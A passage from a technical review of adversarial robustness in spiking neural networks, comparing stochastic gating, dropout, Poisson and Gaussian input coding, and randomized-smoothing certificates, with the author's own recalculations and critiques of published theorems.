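The temperature T, which Ding, Yu and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how closely the soft gate resembles the real one. If p = 0.8 and u = 0.3, for example, z is 0.54, so the real gate opens and the soft gate's value is 0.75. If u is 0.1 instead, z is −0.81, so the real gate closes and the soft gate's value is 0.16. The soft gate serves the same purpose for gates as a surrogate gradient does for spikes.

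Training on classification alone gives the network little reason to block its own spikes. The loss function therefore has two further terms:

loss = classification loss + γ · (penalty on opening probabilities) + β · (penalty on weights)

The first penalty is based on the squares of the opening probabilities, so it pushes them down, the highest ones most strongly. Its strength γ defaults to 5 × 10⁻⁶, presumably so small because a network has many thousands of gates. The second is the weight penalty that RAT uses. The training software keeps every opening probability at 0.1 or above so that the signal doesn't die out.

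With γ at twice its default, the gates in a VGG-11 network had an average opening probability of 0.52. At the default γ, they were probably open more often.

The penalty rewards closing gates, which makes them more random only until their opening probability falls to 0.5. Below that, they become more predictable again. Some of StoG's benefit may therefore come from passing on fewer spikes. Multiplying each spike by the gate's opening probability, instead of drawing a random gate, would test this because it gives the same average input without the randomness. Ding, Yu and colleagues don't report such a test.

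### How a gate differs from dropout

StoG closely resembles dropout, a training technique that turns off a random share of a network's units on each pass so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The software normally disables dropout after training, and rescales the signals so that the average input stays the same. StoG's gates stay active after training, and its equation has no rescaling.

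Some researchers leave dropout on at test time to measure a network's uncertainty. In this method, called Monte Carlo dropout, the network classifies the same image several times with different units missing, and disagreement among its answers indicates uncertainty. An SNN already runs for several time steps per image, so repeating the whole run takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Spiking Neural Networks via MC-dropout* (Sun, Yin and Bohté, 2023) therefore treats each time step as one repetition. It applies dropout to the neurons' output spikes, at a default rate of 0.5, and averages the network's outputs over the steps.

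On CIFAR-10 with eight time steps, Sun and colleagues' network reached 90.8% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for a network with dropout switched off at test time and 90.4% for five full runs of Monte Carlo dropout. Its confidence was also closer to its real accuracy, with an average gap of 0.043 against 0.067 for the comparison network without test-time dropout. These gains can't be credited entirely to dropout, because Sun and colleagues also trained their network to answer correctly at every time step and the comparison network only at the last one. They note that the comparison network would perform notably worse with dropout switched on at test time. A network evidently has to learn to cope with missing spikes, and StoG networks do so because their gates are active throughout training.

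An earlier spiking object detector, in *A Fully Spiking Hybrid Neural Network for Energy-Efficient Object Detection* (2021), also kept dropout on, but used the same random subset of units for every time step of a run. A dropped unit is therefore missing for the whole run, so its absence doesn't average out over the time steps as it does with fresh draws at each step.

| Method | Active at test time | New draw | Probabilities | Purpose |
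|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | No | Every training pass | Set by the designer | Less reliance on single units |
| Dropout of Sun and colleagues | Yes | Every time step | Set by the designer | Estimating uncertainty |
| Dropout in the object detector | Yes | Every run | Set by the designer | Estimating uncertainty |
| StoG | Yes | Every time step | Learned for each neuron | Robustness |

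StoG with a single fixed probability would be dropout left on at test time, apart from the rescaling. Ding, Yu and colleagues don't compare StoG with that simpler version, so it is unclear how much the learned probabilities contribute.

### Results under standard attacks

Ding, Yu and colleagues tested StoG on VGG-11 networks with direct coding and eight time steps. Their adversarial training used FGSM images with a budget of 2/255. The attacks in the table are white-box with a budget of 8/255, and PGD takes seven steps of size 0.01.

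| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: FGSM | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: FGSM | CIFAR-100: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.05% | 12.63% | 0.04% | 73.38% | 5.30% | 0.04% |
| Plain + StoG | 91.64% | 16.22% | 0.28% | 70.44% | 8.27% | 0.49% |
| AT | 91.13% | 41.74% | 23.37% | 67.29% | 20.58% | 11.41% |
| AT + StoG | 90.13% | 45.75% | 27.74% | 66.37% | 24.45% | 14.42% |
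| RAT | 90.39% | 48.46% | 28.08% | 67.41% | 29.23% | 16.52% |
| RAT + StoG | 88.02% | 55.98% | 39.58% | 62.26% | 33.40% | 23.15% |

Gates barely help a network with plain training. Under PGD, the CIFAR-10 network classifies 28 of the 10,000 test images correctly with gates and 4 without. Adding gates increases the number of correctly classified images by 437 for a network trained with AT and by 1,150 for one trained with RAT.

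Adding random gates to RAT improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10. The trade-off is much less favourable on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under PGD rises by 6.6 points and clean accuracy falls by 5.2.

The gates also helped against targeted attacks, in which the attacker aims for one particular wrong class. When Ding, Yu and colleagues picked that class at random, StoG raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 12.89% to 16.97% with plain training, from 54.54% to 59.47% with AT and from 62.24% to 68.52% with RAT. These accuracies are all higher than those under untargeted attacks because it is harder to force one particular mistake than any mistake.

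Adversarial training probably makes the difference because it leaves the attack with little strength to spare. Seven steps of PGD are far more than enough to fool an undefended network, so an attack that loses half its effect at the gates still succeeds. In a network trained with AT or RAT, the attack causes many images to be only narrowly misclassified or only narrowly classified correctly, so weakening it modestly can change the outcome.

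The gates could cause that weakening by blocking part of the disturbance or by giving the attacker poor gradients. A closed gate stops the gradient as well as the spike, so each PGD step gets gradients only through the connections that were open in that run. These tests can't separate the two causes, because each step used a single draw of the gates. Ding, Yu and colleagues therefore also ran attacks that average over several draws.

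The weak result without adversarial training fits earlier work on non-spiking networks. In *Exploring the Back Alleys*, Tan, Elovici and Binder (2019) found that random networks were almost as easy to fool as deterministic ones when the attacker could follow their gradients. The random networks held up better under black-box attacks, although these attacks were more successful when Tan and colleagues prepared the attacked images on a substitute network that was also random.

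### Comparisons with later defences

Wang, Zhang and colleagues list StoG's published results on CIFAR-100 beside those of their own method, TGO. Under seven-step PGD, StoG has the higher accuracy when either method is combined with adversarial training:

| Method | AT alone | AT + method | RAT alone | RAT + method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoG, 8 time steps | 11.41% | 14.42% | 16.52% | 23.15% |
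| TGO, 4 time steps | 8.30% | 12.83% | 11.14% | 18.84% |

StoG leads because the networks of Ding, Yu and colleagues were already more robust even without gates. This may be because the networks ran for more time steps or because the adversarial training differed. TGO improves slightly more over its own baseline than StoG does, by 4.5 points against 3.0 with AT and 7.7 against 6.6 with RAT. TGO also loses less clean accuracy when combined with RAT.

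In *MPD-SGR*, a defence with no random parts scored higher than StoG. During training, it penalises membrane potentials that lie where the surrogate gradient has a slope, much as TGO's penalty does. The two defences were compared on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and number of time steps. With AT, it reached 33.38% accuracy under seven-step PGD, compared with 27.74% for StoG, and its clean accuracy was about half a point higher. With plain training, it reached 20.55% under PGD, compared with 0.28% for StoG.

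A seven-step attack is a lenient test for this kind of penalty, since TGO with plain training lost nearly all its protection against a forty-step attack. But *MPD-SGR* reports gains of a similar size under black-box attacks, which suggests that the method does more than hide gradients.

The paper's figures for StoG on CIFAR-100 don't match the original ones. It gives StoG with AT an accuracy of 9.77% under PGD, where Ding, Yu and colleagues reported 14.42%, and a clean accuracy of 69.24% instead of 66.37%. Gates that open more often could produce this pattern, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also lists an accuracy of only 3.23% for StoG under the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, while every other defence in that comparison scores about the same under both attacks. The CIFAR-10 figures match the original ones, so they are a safer basis for comparison.

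Newer work has tried randomness and gating separately. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, round pixel values up or down at random before they enter the network. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 9.43% with plain training, and with AT the rounding raised it from 17.18% to 24.94%, but they did not compare the method with StoG. The gates in *A Brain-Inspired Gating Mechanism Unlocks Robust Computation in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) depend on neuron activity and are not random. On recordings of spoken digits, a network with these gates was over 35 percentage points more accurate under PGD than one with LIF neurons, so gating may help even without randomness.

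Wang, Zhao and colleagues criticise random defences, including StoG, because they may make a network's answers vary too much from one run to the next. They don't measure this variation for StoG, but the original results give a rough idea of it. For the CIFAR-10 network with RAT and gates, Ding, Yu and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 39.58% under PGD, while their attack success rate implies 39.73%. For the same network without gates, the two figures match exactly. Fresh gate draws probably explain the gap of 15 images in 10,000. Overall accuracy therefore seems stable, but many images could still get different answers on different runs if the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out.

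## Does random coding of the input protect the network, and can that be proved?

Random gates can also be placed before the first layer, where they turn the image into random spikes. This is Poisson coding, which SNN researchers used for years before they studied it as a defence. With noise at the input, unlike most noise deeper in the network, a method called randomized smoothing can sometimes prove that no attack below a certain size changes the network's answer. So far, the proofs only cover attacks much smaller than the usual tests allow.

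### Poisson coding

In Poisson coding, a pixel value x between 0 and 1 produces a spike with probability x at each time step. A value of 0.5 therefore produces four spikes in eight steps on average, but the count varies from run to run. (Despite the name, each draw is a simple coin toss.)

The variance of each draw is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 for a mid-grey value and zero for pure black or white. Averaging over T steps divides the variance by T, so a longer run gives the network a more accurate version of the input, including the attacker's changes.

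In their 2025 paper on signed rate encoding, Mukhoty and colleagues calculated that two random codings of the same CIFAR-10 image differ on average in 994 of 3,072 positions at each time step. An attack that shifts every pixel value by 8/255 alters only about 96 spikes per step if the random draws stay the same (own calculation). The attack can still succeed because the attacker chooses all 96 changes to push in a harmful direction, while the changes from the noise largely cancel out.

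Like a spike or a gate, the random draw has no useful derivative, so attackers usually work around it with a straight-through estimator, which treats the spike as equal to the pixel value. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024) found that their Poisson-coded network kept 76.23% accuracy under a PGD attack that assumed direct coding, but only 37.37% under one that accounted for the random coding.

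### A gate on an input that is always 1

Ding, Yu and colleagues point out that Poisson coding works like a StoG gate whose incoming spike is always 1 and whose opening probability is the pixel value:

input at step t = g(t) · 1, where g(t) = 1 with probability x

In Poisson coding, every pixel sends a constant stream of ones, and its brightness determines how often they get through. Ding, Yu and colleagues conclude that their theorems about gates also explain why this coding resists attacks.

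The two methods are equivalent for a fixed image, but the attacker intervenes at different points. In StoG, the attacker can change the spikes but not the opening probabilities, so a closed gate blocks part of the attack. In Poisson coding, the gates act on a constant stream of ones, and the attacker changes the opening probabilities. If a pixel value rises from 0.50 to 0.53, the average input to the first layer rises by 0.03, as it would with direct coding. Poisson coding therefore adds noise to the attack without weakening it on average, so any protection must come from the noise.

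### From the first tests to the latest

The early evidence came from Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), who found in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* that SNNs were harder to fool than comparable non-spiking networks. They attributed this to Poisson coding and the neurons' non-linear response. According to Ding, Yu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues also judged Poisson coding more robust than direct coding in 2022.

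Shorter runs made Poisson-coded networks more robust. In *HIRE-SNN*, Kundu, Pedram and Beerel (2021) tested whether shorter runs also help with direct coding. They found no significant gain in robustness, and accuracy on clean images fell. This would be expected if the protection comes from noise, because direct coding has no noise for a longer run to average out.

The table compares the two codings on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The 2020 figures, for Sharmin and colleagues' method, come from *RSC-SNN* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). The last row comes from the 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues on random rounding of pixel values.

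| Source of the Poisson result | PGD steps | Direct: clean | Direct: PGD | Poisson: clean | Poisson: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharmin and colleagues, 2020 | 7 | – | – | 89.30% | 3.80% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | 7 | 90.69% | 0.03% | 83.18% | 22.16% |
| Mukhoty and colleagues, 2024 | 7 | 92.15% | 0.10% | 79.55% | 37.37% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 50 | 90.85% | 0.00% | 81.67% | 14.66% |

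Poisson coding clearly helps against these attacks, but the size of the gain varies widely, partly because networks run for different numbers of time steps. Mukhoty and colleagues (2024) ran theirs for only four. When they used eight, clean accuracy rose from 79.55% to 83.77% and accuracy under PGD fell from 37.37% to 32.48%.

Signed rate encoding gives a similar result with the number of steps held constant. It subtracts the average brightness from the image and codes negative values as negative spikes, which usually makes the coding less noisy. With four steps, clean accuracy rose from 78.79% to 82.05%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 38.87% to 36.88%.

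Liu and colleagues ran the most demanding of these tests, trying several surrogate functions and reporting the strongest attack. On CIFAR-100, Poisson coding lowered clean accuracy from 73.44% to 54.07%, and accuracy under fifty-step PGD was 7.93%. In their black-box test on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 62.89% with Poisson coding and 7.38% with direct coding. However, they generated the adversarial images on directly coded networks, and attacks that ignore the random coding are weak.

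Poisson coding also combines well with adversarial training. In 2024, Mukhoty and colleagues trained a Poisson-coded network and a directly coded network with the RAT penalty, both on PGD images at the full 8/255. The Poisson-coded network reached 51.59% accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.44% for the directly coded one, but its clean accuracy was seven points lower.

All these attackers changed the image before the network coded it. Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) also consider an attacker who can change the spikes after coding. Changing 20 of the 3,072 spikes at each step cut accuracy from 78.79% to 28.74%, so the device has to protect the coded input as well as the image.

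### Gaussian noise on the image

Wu and colleagues replaced the coin tosses with Gaussian noise and called the method Randomized Smoothing Coding (RSC). The network adds a random number to every pixel value and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1:

noisy pixel = clamp(x + ξ), where ξ has mean 0 and variance σ²

One version draws the noise once per image and repeats the noisy picture at every time step, while the other draws fresh noise at each step. Wu and colleagues used fixed noise for their main results because they found it gave much more robustness, although it also reduced clean accuracy more. Unlike fixed noise, fresh noise partly averages out over the time steps.

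The accuracies below are for white-box attacks using seven steps of PGD at 8/255. ImageNet contains more than a million larger photographs.

| Data and network | Coding | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-5 | Direct | 90.69% | 6.19% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-5 | Poisson | 83.18% | 31.20% | 22.16% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-5 | RSC, variance 0.1 | 80.29% | 51.29% | 37.28% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-5 | RSC, variance 0.5 | 78.67% | 66.61% | 58.94% |
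| ImageNet, SEW-ResNet-18 | Direct | 64.40% | 4.56% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, SEW-ResNet-18 | Poisson | 52.29% | 15.73% | 4.70% |
| ImageNet, SEW-ResNet-18 | RSC, variance 0.1 | 53.79% | 25.86% | 7.38% |

On CIFAR-10, the highest noise level raises accuracy under PGD by almost 59 points and lowers clean accuracy by 12. On ImageNet, the network gains 7 points under PGD but loses more than 10 points of clean accuracy. Each PGD step used one draw of the noise, and accuracy under attack drops when the attacker averages over several draws.

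Wu and colleagues also tested black-box attacks, using adversarial images made on a separately trained network of the same architecture. Under black-box PGD on CIFAR-10, RSC with variance 0.1 kept 49.55% accuracy, compared with 36.15% for Poisson coding and 3.52% for direct coding. Training RSC networks to imitate a non-spiking network recovered 1.74 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and raised accuracy under white-box PGD by 2.70 points.

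Wu and colleagues attribute RSC's advantage over Poisson coding to the variance of the noise. In Poisson coding, the variance depends on the pixel value, so an attack changes the noise as well as the image. Raising a pixel value from 0.10 to 0.13, for example, raises the variance from 0.09 to about 0.11. RSC's Gaussian noise has the same variance whatever the attacker does, and they argue that this makes it more stable.

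The amount of noise offers a simpler explanation. Mukhoty and colleagues' count of differing spikes implies that Poisson coding on CIFAR-10 has an average variance of about 0.16 per step (own calculation). Wu and colleagues ran their Poisson networks for 16 steps, twice as many as their RSC networks, and averaging over those 16 steps reduces the variance to about 0.01. Fixed Gaussian noise with variance 0.1 is ten times as strong.

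One of their results supports this explanation. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, they tested RSC with a variance of just 0.01. Its accuracy was 48.33% on clean images and 2.15% under PGD, almost the same as Poisson coding's 48.14% and 2.68%.

The clamp also matters at the highest noise level, a variance of 0.5. About 48% of mid-grey pixel values become pure black or pure white, and a black value averages 0.26 after noise and clamping (own calculation). A small change to a clamped pixel value has no effect in that run, and no gradient flows back through it. The clamp therefore removes part of the attack and part of the picture from the network's input, as well as part of the gradient available to the attacker. Wu and colleagues' theorems do not account for the clamp.

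### What randomized smoothing guarantees

RSC takes its name from randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into a vote. The software adds Gaussian noise to the image, classifies the result, repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the image shorter than R can alter the winner. Mukhoty and colleagues quote the formula in their 2024 paper:

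R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

p₁ is the probability of the winning class and p₂ that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. R is an L2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁).

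The noisy versions of an image form a cloud around it, and an attack moves the whole cloud without changing its shape. For a given p₁, the most vulnerable classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. With a 90% vote, that boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. The attack has to move the centre to the boundary before the vote drops to 50%. The argument holds for any classifier, including an SNN, with the clamp counted as part of the network.

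For RSC with variance 0.1, σ is 0.316, so a 90% vote certifies a radius of about 0.41 (own calculation). A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than four times that radius. Certifying 1.74 at this noise level would require a vote so close to unanimous that confirming it would take hundreds of millions of runs. With variance 0.5, a vote of about 99.3% would be enough to certify 1.74.

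The theorem also limits how far an attack can lower the chance that a single noisy run gives the correct class. For an image with a 90% chance before the attack, the table shows the lowest chance the theorem allows when every pixel value changes by the same amount (own calculation).

| Change to every value | L2 length | Variance 0.1 | Variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 72% | 84% |
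| 2/255 | 0.43 | 46% | 75% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 7% | 52% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.001% | 12% |

These are worst cases, and a real network may do much better. But at 8/255, the theorem guarantees almost nothing for RSC with variance 0.1, so the 37.28% that Wu and colleagues measured is a purely experimental result.

The certificate also applies to a different classifier from the one Wu and colleagues tested. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, points out that the guarantee belongs to the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over many noisy runs. Wu and colleagues appear to classify each image with a single noisy run. Just inside the certified radius, the correct class may get barely more than half the votes. The vote is then still right, but a single run is wrong almost half the time.

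Voting usually takes tens of thousands of noisy runs per image, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method replaces most of these runs with calculation and reduces the computation by nearly a factor of ten, though it was developed for classifiers in general and not for SNNs in particular.

Redrawing the noise at each time step weakens the guarantee, because the network receives the same attack under T different noise patterns and can average the noise away. The radius shrinks by a factor of √T, from 0.41 to 0.14 with eight steps (own calculation). Wu and colleagues also found that fixed noise protects better.

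### Why matching the average and the variance isn't enough

Wu and colleagues describe Poisson coding and randomized smoothing as equivalent because both add noise around the original pixel value and have a comparable mean and variance. They also show that the coded images look alike once averaged over the time steps. But any coding whose average matches the original pixel value gives a similar image after averaging, including direct coding, which adds no noise.

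A certificate depends on the full distribution of the noise. Suppose a defence adds +0.3 or −0.3 to a pixel value with equal probability. This noise has the same mean (zero) and variance (0.09) as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A pixel value of 0.50 becomes 0.20 or 0.80. If an attack first raises the pixel value to 0.53, it becomes 0.23 or 0.83. The two sets of values don't overlap, so a network could in principle react to the attack on every run. With Gaussian noise, both pixel values can produce any noisy value, and the network can't reliably tell them apart.

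Poisson coding has a similar weakness in black areas, where it produces no noise. If an attacker raises 100 black values by 8/255 each, they produce about 50 spikes over 16 time steps, compared with none on the clean image (own calculation). A network that is sensitive to spikes in that area would change its answer every time. With fixed Gaussian noise of variance 0.1, the same attack could lower a 90% vote no lower than 61%. A guarantee for Poisson coding therefore needs its own proof.

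### A theorem for Poisson coding

Mukhoty and colleagues supplied that proof in 2024, and describe it as the first provable guarantee of this kind for SNNs. It measures an attack by its L1 length, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. With one time step, the winning class can't change as long as

‖δ‖₁ < (p₁ − p₂) / 2

The proof first bounds the effect of changing one pixel value. Raising it by 0.01 changes its spike in 1% of draws, so even if the network's answer depended entirely on that spike, the probability of any class would change by at most 0.01. Adding these bounds over all pixel values shows that an attack can't change any class probability by more than the attack's L1 length. The most likely class might lose that much probability while the runner-up gains it, so the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same for attacks with an L1 length up to half the gap between the two probabilities.

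With several time steps, each pixel value controls several draws. Mukhoty and colleagues prove that the probability then moves by at most T · 3^(T−1) times the L1 length, which gives

‖δ‖₁ < (p₁ − p₂) / (2T · 3^(T−1))

For their four-step networks, the factor is 108. They classified each image 100 times, calculated a lower bound for p₁ with an error rate of 1%, and counted an image as certified at a given radius if it was classified correctly and the guarantee covered that radius.

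This factor is larger than necessary. The one-step argument applies separately to each of the T draws, so the total effect is at most T times the L1 length (own calculation). With four steps, the factor falls from 108 to 4, and the same votes certify radii 27 times as large. No general factor can be smaller than T, because a network that reacts to any spike from a black pixel responds T times as strongly when that pixel becomes slightly brighter.

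The table gives both radii as the total number of brightness levels an attacker may change across the whole image, where one level is 1/255. The certified accuracies are for networks without adversarial training. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-100 is a hundred-class subset of ImageNet.

| Published radius | Recalculated radius | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | SVHN |
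|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 levels | 6.4 levels | 72.48% | 41.80% | 51.38% | 81.67% |
| 0.47 levels | 12.8 levels | 67.62% | 37.62% | 46.70% | 76.85% |
| 0.71 levels | 19.1 levels | 60.29% | 32.02% | 41.04% | 69.15% |
| 0.94 levels | 25.5 levels | 49.71% | 25.36% | 33.54% | 56.67% |
| 1.06 levels | 28.7 levels | 37.01% | 18.49% | 24.52% | 41.18% |

Ordinary images store brightness in whole levels, so a radius below one level covers no image except the original. Only the last published radius allows any change, of one level in one pixel value. Mukhoty and colleagues acknowledge that their radius shrinks quickly with T and suggest that a tighter bound might help.

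Even the recalculated radii are tiny compared with the usual attacks. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8 levels each makes a total change of 24,576 levels, over 800 times the largest radius in the table. An L1 guarantee is better suited to attacks on a few pixels. The largest radius would cover a change of 28 levels to a single pixel value.

Adversarial training raised certified accuracy only from 37.01% to 38.78% at the largest radius on CIFAR-10, although it raised accuracy under the usual PGD attack by 14 points. The theorem evidently captures little of what makes these networks hard to attack in practice.

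The one-step argument also covers the random rounding of Liu and colleagues, which rounds each pixel value up or down to a multiple of 1/N. With N = 1 this is Poisson coding, and as N grows it approaches direct coding. A small change to a pixel value alters the rounded value N times as often as it alters a Poisson spike, so the same vote gives a certified radius 1/N as large (own calculation).

### Other certificates and noise inside the network

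Some certificates for SNNs don't use randomness. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) adapted certified training to SNNs. Mukhoty and colleagues describe the method as bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that any allowed change to the image could produce. The image is certified if the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case. Seong, Kim and Ko (2024) also work on formal proofs for SNNs in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*.

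Exact methods are hard to apply to large networks. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks whose neurons fire at random. It discusses earlier work that models such a network as a Markov chain, which is a set of possible states with probabilities of moving between them. The number of states grows exponentially with the size of the network, so the tool merges states to reduce it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) concludes that randomized smoothing has so far scaled better than exact methods to large models and datasets.

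Wang, Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate upper limit on how far an attack can move the output of a network with TGO, their noisy-neuron defence. The limit depends on the worst spike pattern the attacker can reach within the budget. The derivation treats the network as deterministic, so the limit doesn't measure the benefit of the noise.

Randomized smoothing can nevertheless cover some noise inside a network. Suppose that a directly coded network adds fresh Gaussian noise to the membrane potentials of its first layer at every step. An attack then only moves the centre of the noise, as it does when the noise is on the image. Later layers just process the noisy result. A vote over many runs then has the certified radius (own calculation)

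R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁) / (√T · ‖W‖)

where ‖W‖ is the most by which the first layer's weights can stretch the L2 length of a change. With TGO's noise level of 0.63, four time steps, a 90% vote and weights that don't stretch the change at all (an assumption), the radius is about 0.40. This is close to the radius for RSC with variance 0.1, and far below the 1.74 of a full 8/255 attack.

The argument fails if the first layer has no noise, because a tiny change to the image can push a neuron over its threshold and send a whole extra spike to the next layer. If an attack flips many spikes at once, the resulting change can be larger than the noise added afterwards. Random gates after an otherwise deterministic first layer have the same problem.

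## Do the mathematical arguments show that randomness helps?

Researchers have published three main arguments that randomness should make an SNN harder to fool: noise softens the firing threshold, noise helps a neuron recover from a disturbance, and random gates shrink the disturbance as it passes through the layers. The first argument holds only for neurons close to their threshold. The proof behind the second fails for the kind of noise that noisy LIF neurons use, and the published bounds behind the third are looser with gates than without them.

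### A softer threshold

The first argument comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who use it to justify the noisy neurons in TGO. If an attack shifts a neuron's potential by a small amount ΔV, its firing probability changes by about

ΔP ≈ ΔV · φ(z)/σ, where z = (θ − V)/σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, φ is the standard bell curve, and z is the distance to the threshold in standard deviations. More noise lowers ΔP only if the potential is within one standard deviation of the threshold (z between −1 and 1). Further away, more noise makes the neuron more sensitive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give this condition in their main text but omit it from the theorem in their appendix.

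The table shows how much the firing probability rises when an attack adds 0.1 to the potential of a neuron with a threshold of 1 (own calculation).

| Potential | No noise | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 100 points | 13.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 0 | 9.4 points | 5.8 points |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 0 | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0 | 0.2 points | 2.6 points |

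Noise protects the neuron in the first row and exposes the other three, which would have ignored the attack without it.

These effects can cancel out across a layer. Suppose 1,000 neurons have potentials spread evenly between 0 and 2, and an attack raises each potential by 0.1. Without noise, the 50 neurons between 0.9 and 1 start to fire. With a noise level of 0.3, the attack makes many more neurons slightly more likely to fire, but the expected number of extra spikes is still 50 (own calculation). This is because noise spreads the rise in firing probability from 0 to 1 over a wider range of potentials without changing the total rise.

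Noise does reduce the total number of extra spikes if many potentials are close to the threshold, but TGO's penalty pushes them away from it. If the penalty moves 40% of the neurons in this example out of the range within 0.2 of the threshold, the attack causes 30 extra spikes without noise and about 40 with it (own calculation). By this measure, the two parts of TGO work against each other. Yet networks trained with RAT and the penalty did better under forty-step PGD when they also had noise, so the softer threshold can't be the whole explanation.

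Spreading the response over many neurons could itself help. If the next layer's weights were all the same size and had random signs, 50 whole spikes would typically shift its input by about 7 times the size of one weight, compared with about 2 times for the same total spread thinly (own calculation). But an attacker who follows the gradient makes the small changes add up instead of partly cancelling, and then the total matters.

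Noise reduces only the extra effect of an attack, and it also makes neurons flip when there is no attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use a formula for these accidental flips to show that neurons near the threshold are fragile, but their defence makes such flips common.

### Faster recovery from an error

Ma and colleagues argue that noise helps a neuron recover from a disturbance. They imagine two copies of a layer that receive the same input and noise but start with slightly different membrane potentials. The difference between the copies is the error. Their theorem bounds the error's long-run growth rate, known as the Lyapunov exponent. If the rate is negative, the error shrinks exponentially.

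The theorem allows for two kinds of noise. Additive noise has the same size whatever the neuron's state, while multiplicative noise grows with the signal. With σ for the strength of the additive noise, m for that of the multiplicative noise and τ for the time constant of the leak, the limits are

−1/τ − σ²/2 − m² − 2σm ≤ growth rate ≤ −1/τ − σ²/2 + m²/2 + σm

Noisy LIF neurons have only additive noise, so m is zero and both limits become −1/τ − σ²/2. Without noise, the rate would be −1/τ. Ma and colleagues conclude that noise makes the error shrink faster, which they call "faster self-correction".

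Working through a few steps by hand shows that this can't be right. In the table, two copies of a neuron start at 0.40 and 0.50, with a decay factor of 0.5 and an input of 0.20 at each step. The noise values are invented.

| Step | Shared noise | First copy | Second copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.4000 | 0.5000 | 0.1000 |
| 1 | +0.12 | 0.5200 | 0.5700 | 0.0500 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.2600 | 0.2850 | 0.0250 |
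| 3 | +0.05 | 0.3800 | 0.3925 | 0.0125 |

Both copies receive the same random number, so it cancels when one potential is subtracted from the other. The difference therefore halves at every step, and the growth rate is −1/τ at any noise level, including zero.

The proof wrongly assumes that the noise in the two copies differs by at least σ times the error. With shared additive noise, the difference is always zero, so the assumption holds only if σ is zero too. The mistake may come from notation in an earlier theorem. *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2021) gave a similar bound for non-spiking networks that process sequences. It uses the same two symbols for the strengths of the two kinds of noise and, in the theorem, for the limits on how much the noise differs between copies. Ma and colleagues put the strength of the additive noise where the lower limit belongs.

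Even if the formula were correct, the benefit would be small. With a noise level of 0.3 and a decay factor of 0.5, about 48% of the error would remain after each step instead of 50% (own calculation).

Giving both copies the same noise is a legitimate way to compare an attacked run with what would have happened on the clean image. With separate noise, the copies' potentials would keep differing by about 0.49, with or without an attack (own calculation, ignoring spikes).

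The theorem also describes an easier situation than a real attack. It covers a single error over unlimited time in a neuron that doesn't fire. Under direct coding, the attack repeats at every step, and some of Ma and colleagues' networks ran for only two steps. Firing can also enlarge an error suddenly, as the error equation of Ding, Pan and colleagues shows. If two copies of a neuron have potentials of 0.98 and 1.02, only the second fires and resets to zero, so the difference between them jumps from 0.04 to 0.98.

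### Noise that scales with the signal

Multiplicative noise doesn't cancel in this way, because the copy with the larger signal also receives more noise. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural SDE*, analysed it in a continuous version of the residual network, where depth plays the part of time. For noise equal to σ times the hidden state, they proved that

growth rate ≤ L − σ²/2

where L limits how quickly the network without noise can magnify a difference. If σ² is larger than 2L, any error dies away with probability 1.

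Random multiplication can shrink an error even when the average factor is 1. Suppose each coin toss multiplies the error by either 1.5 or 0.5. One toss of each kind multiplies it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so ten tosses, five of each kind, reduce it to 24% of its original size. The average over all runs doesn't change, because a few runs end with very large errors. One run in 1,024 multiplies the error by 58. The theorem describes typical runs in the long term, so it doesn't rule out large errors in a short run.

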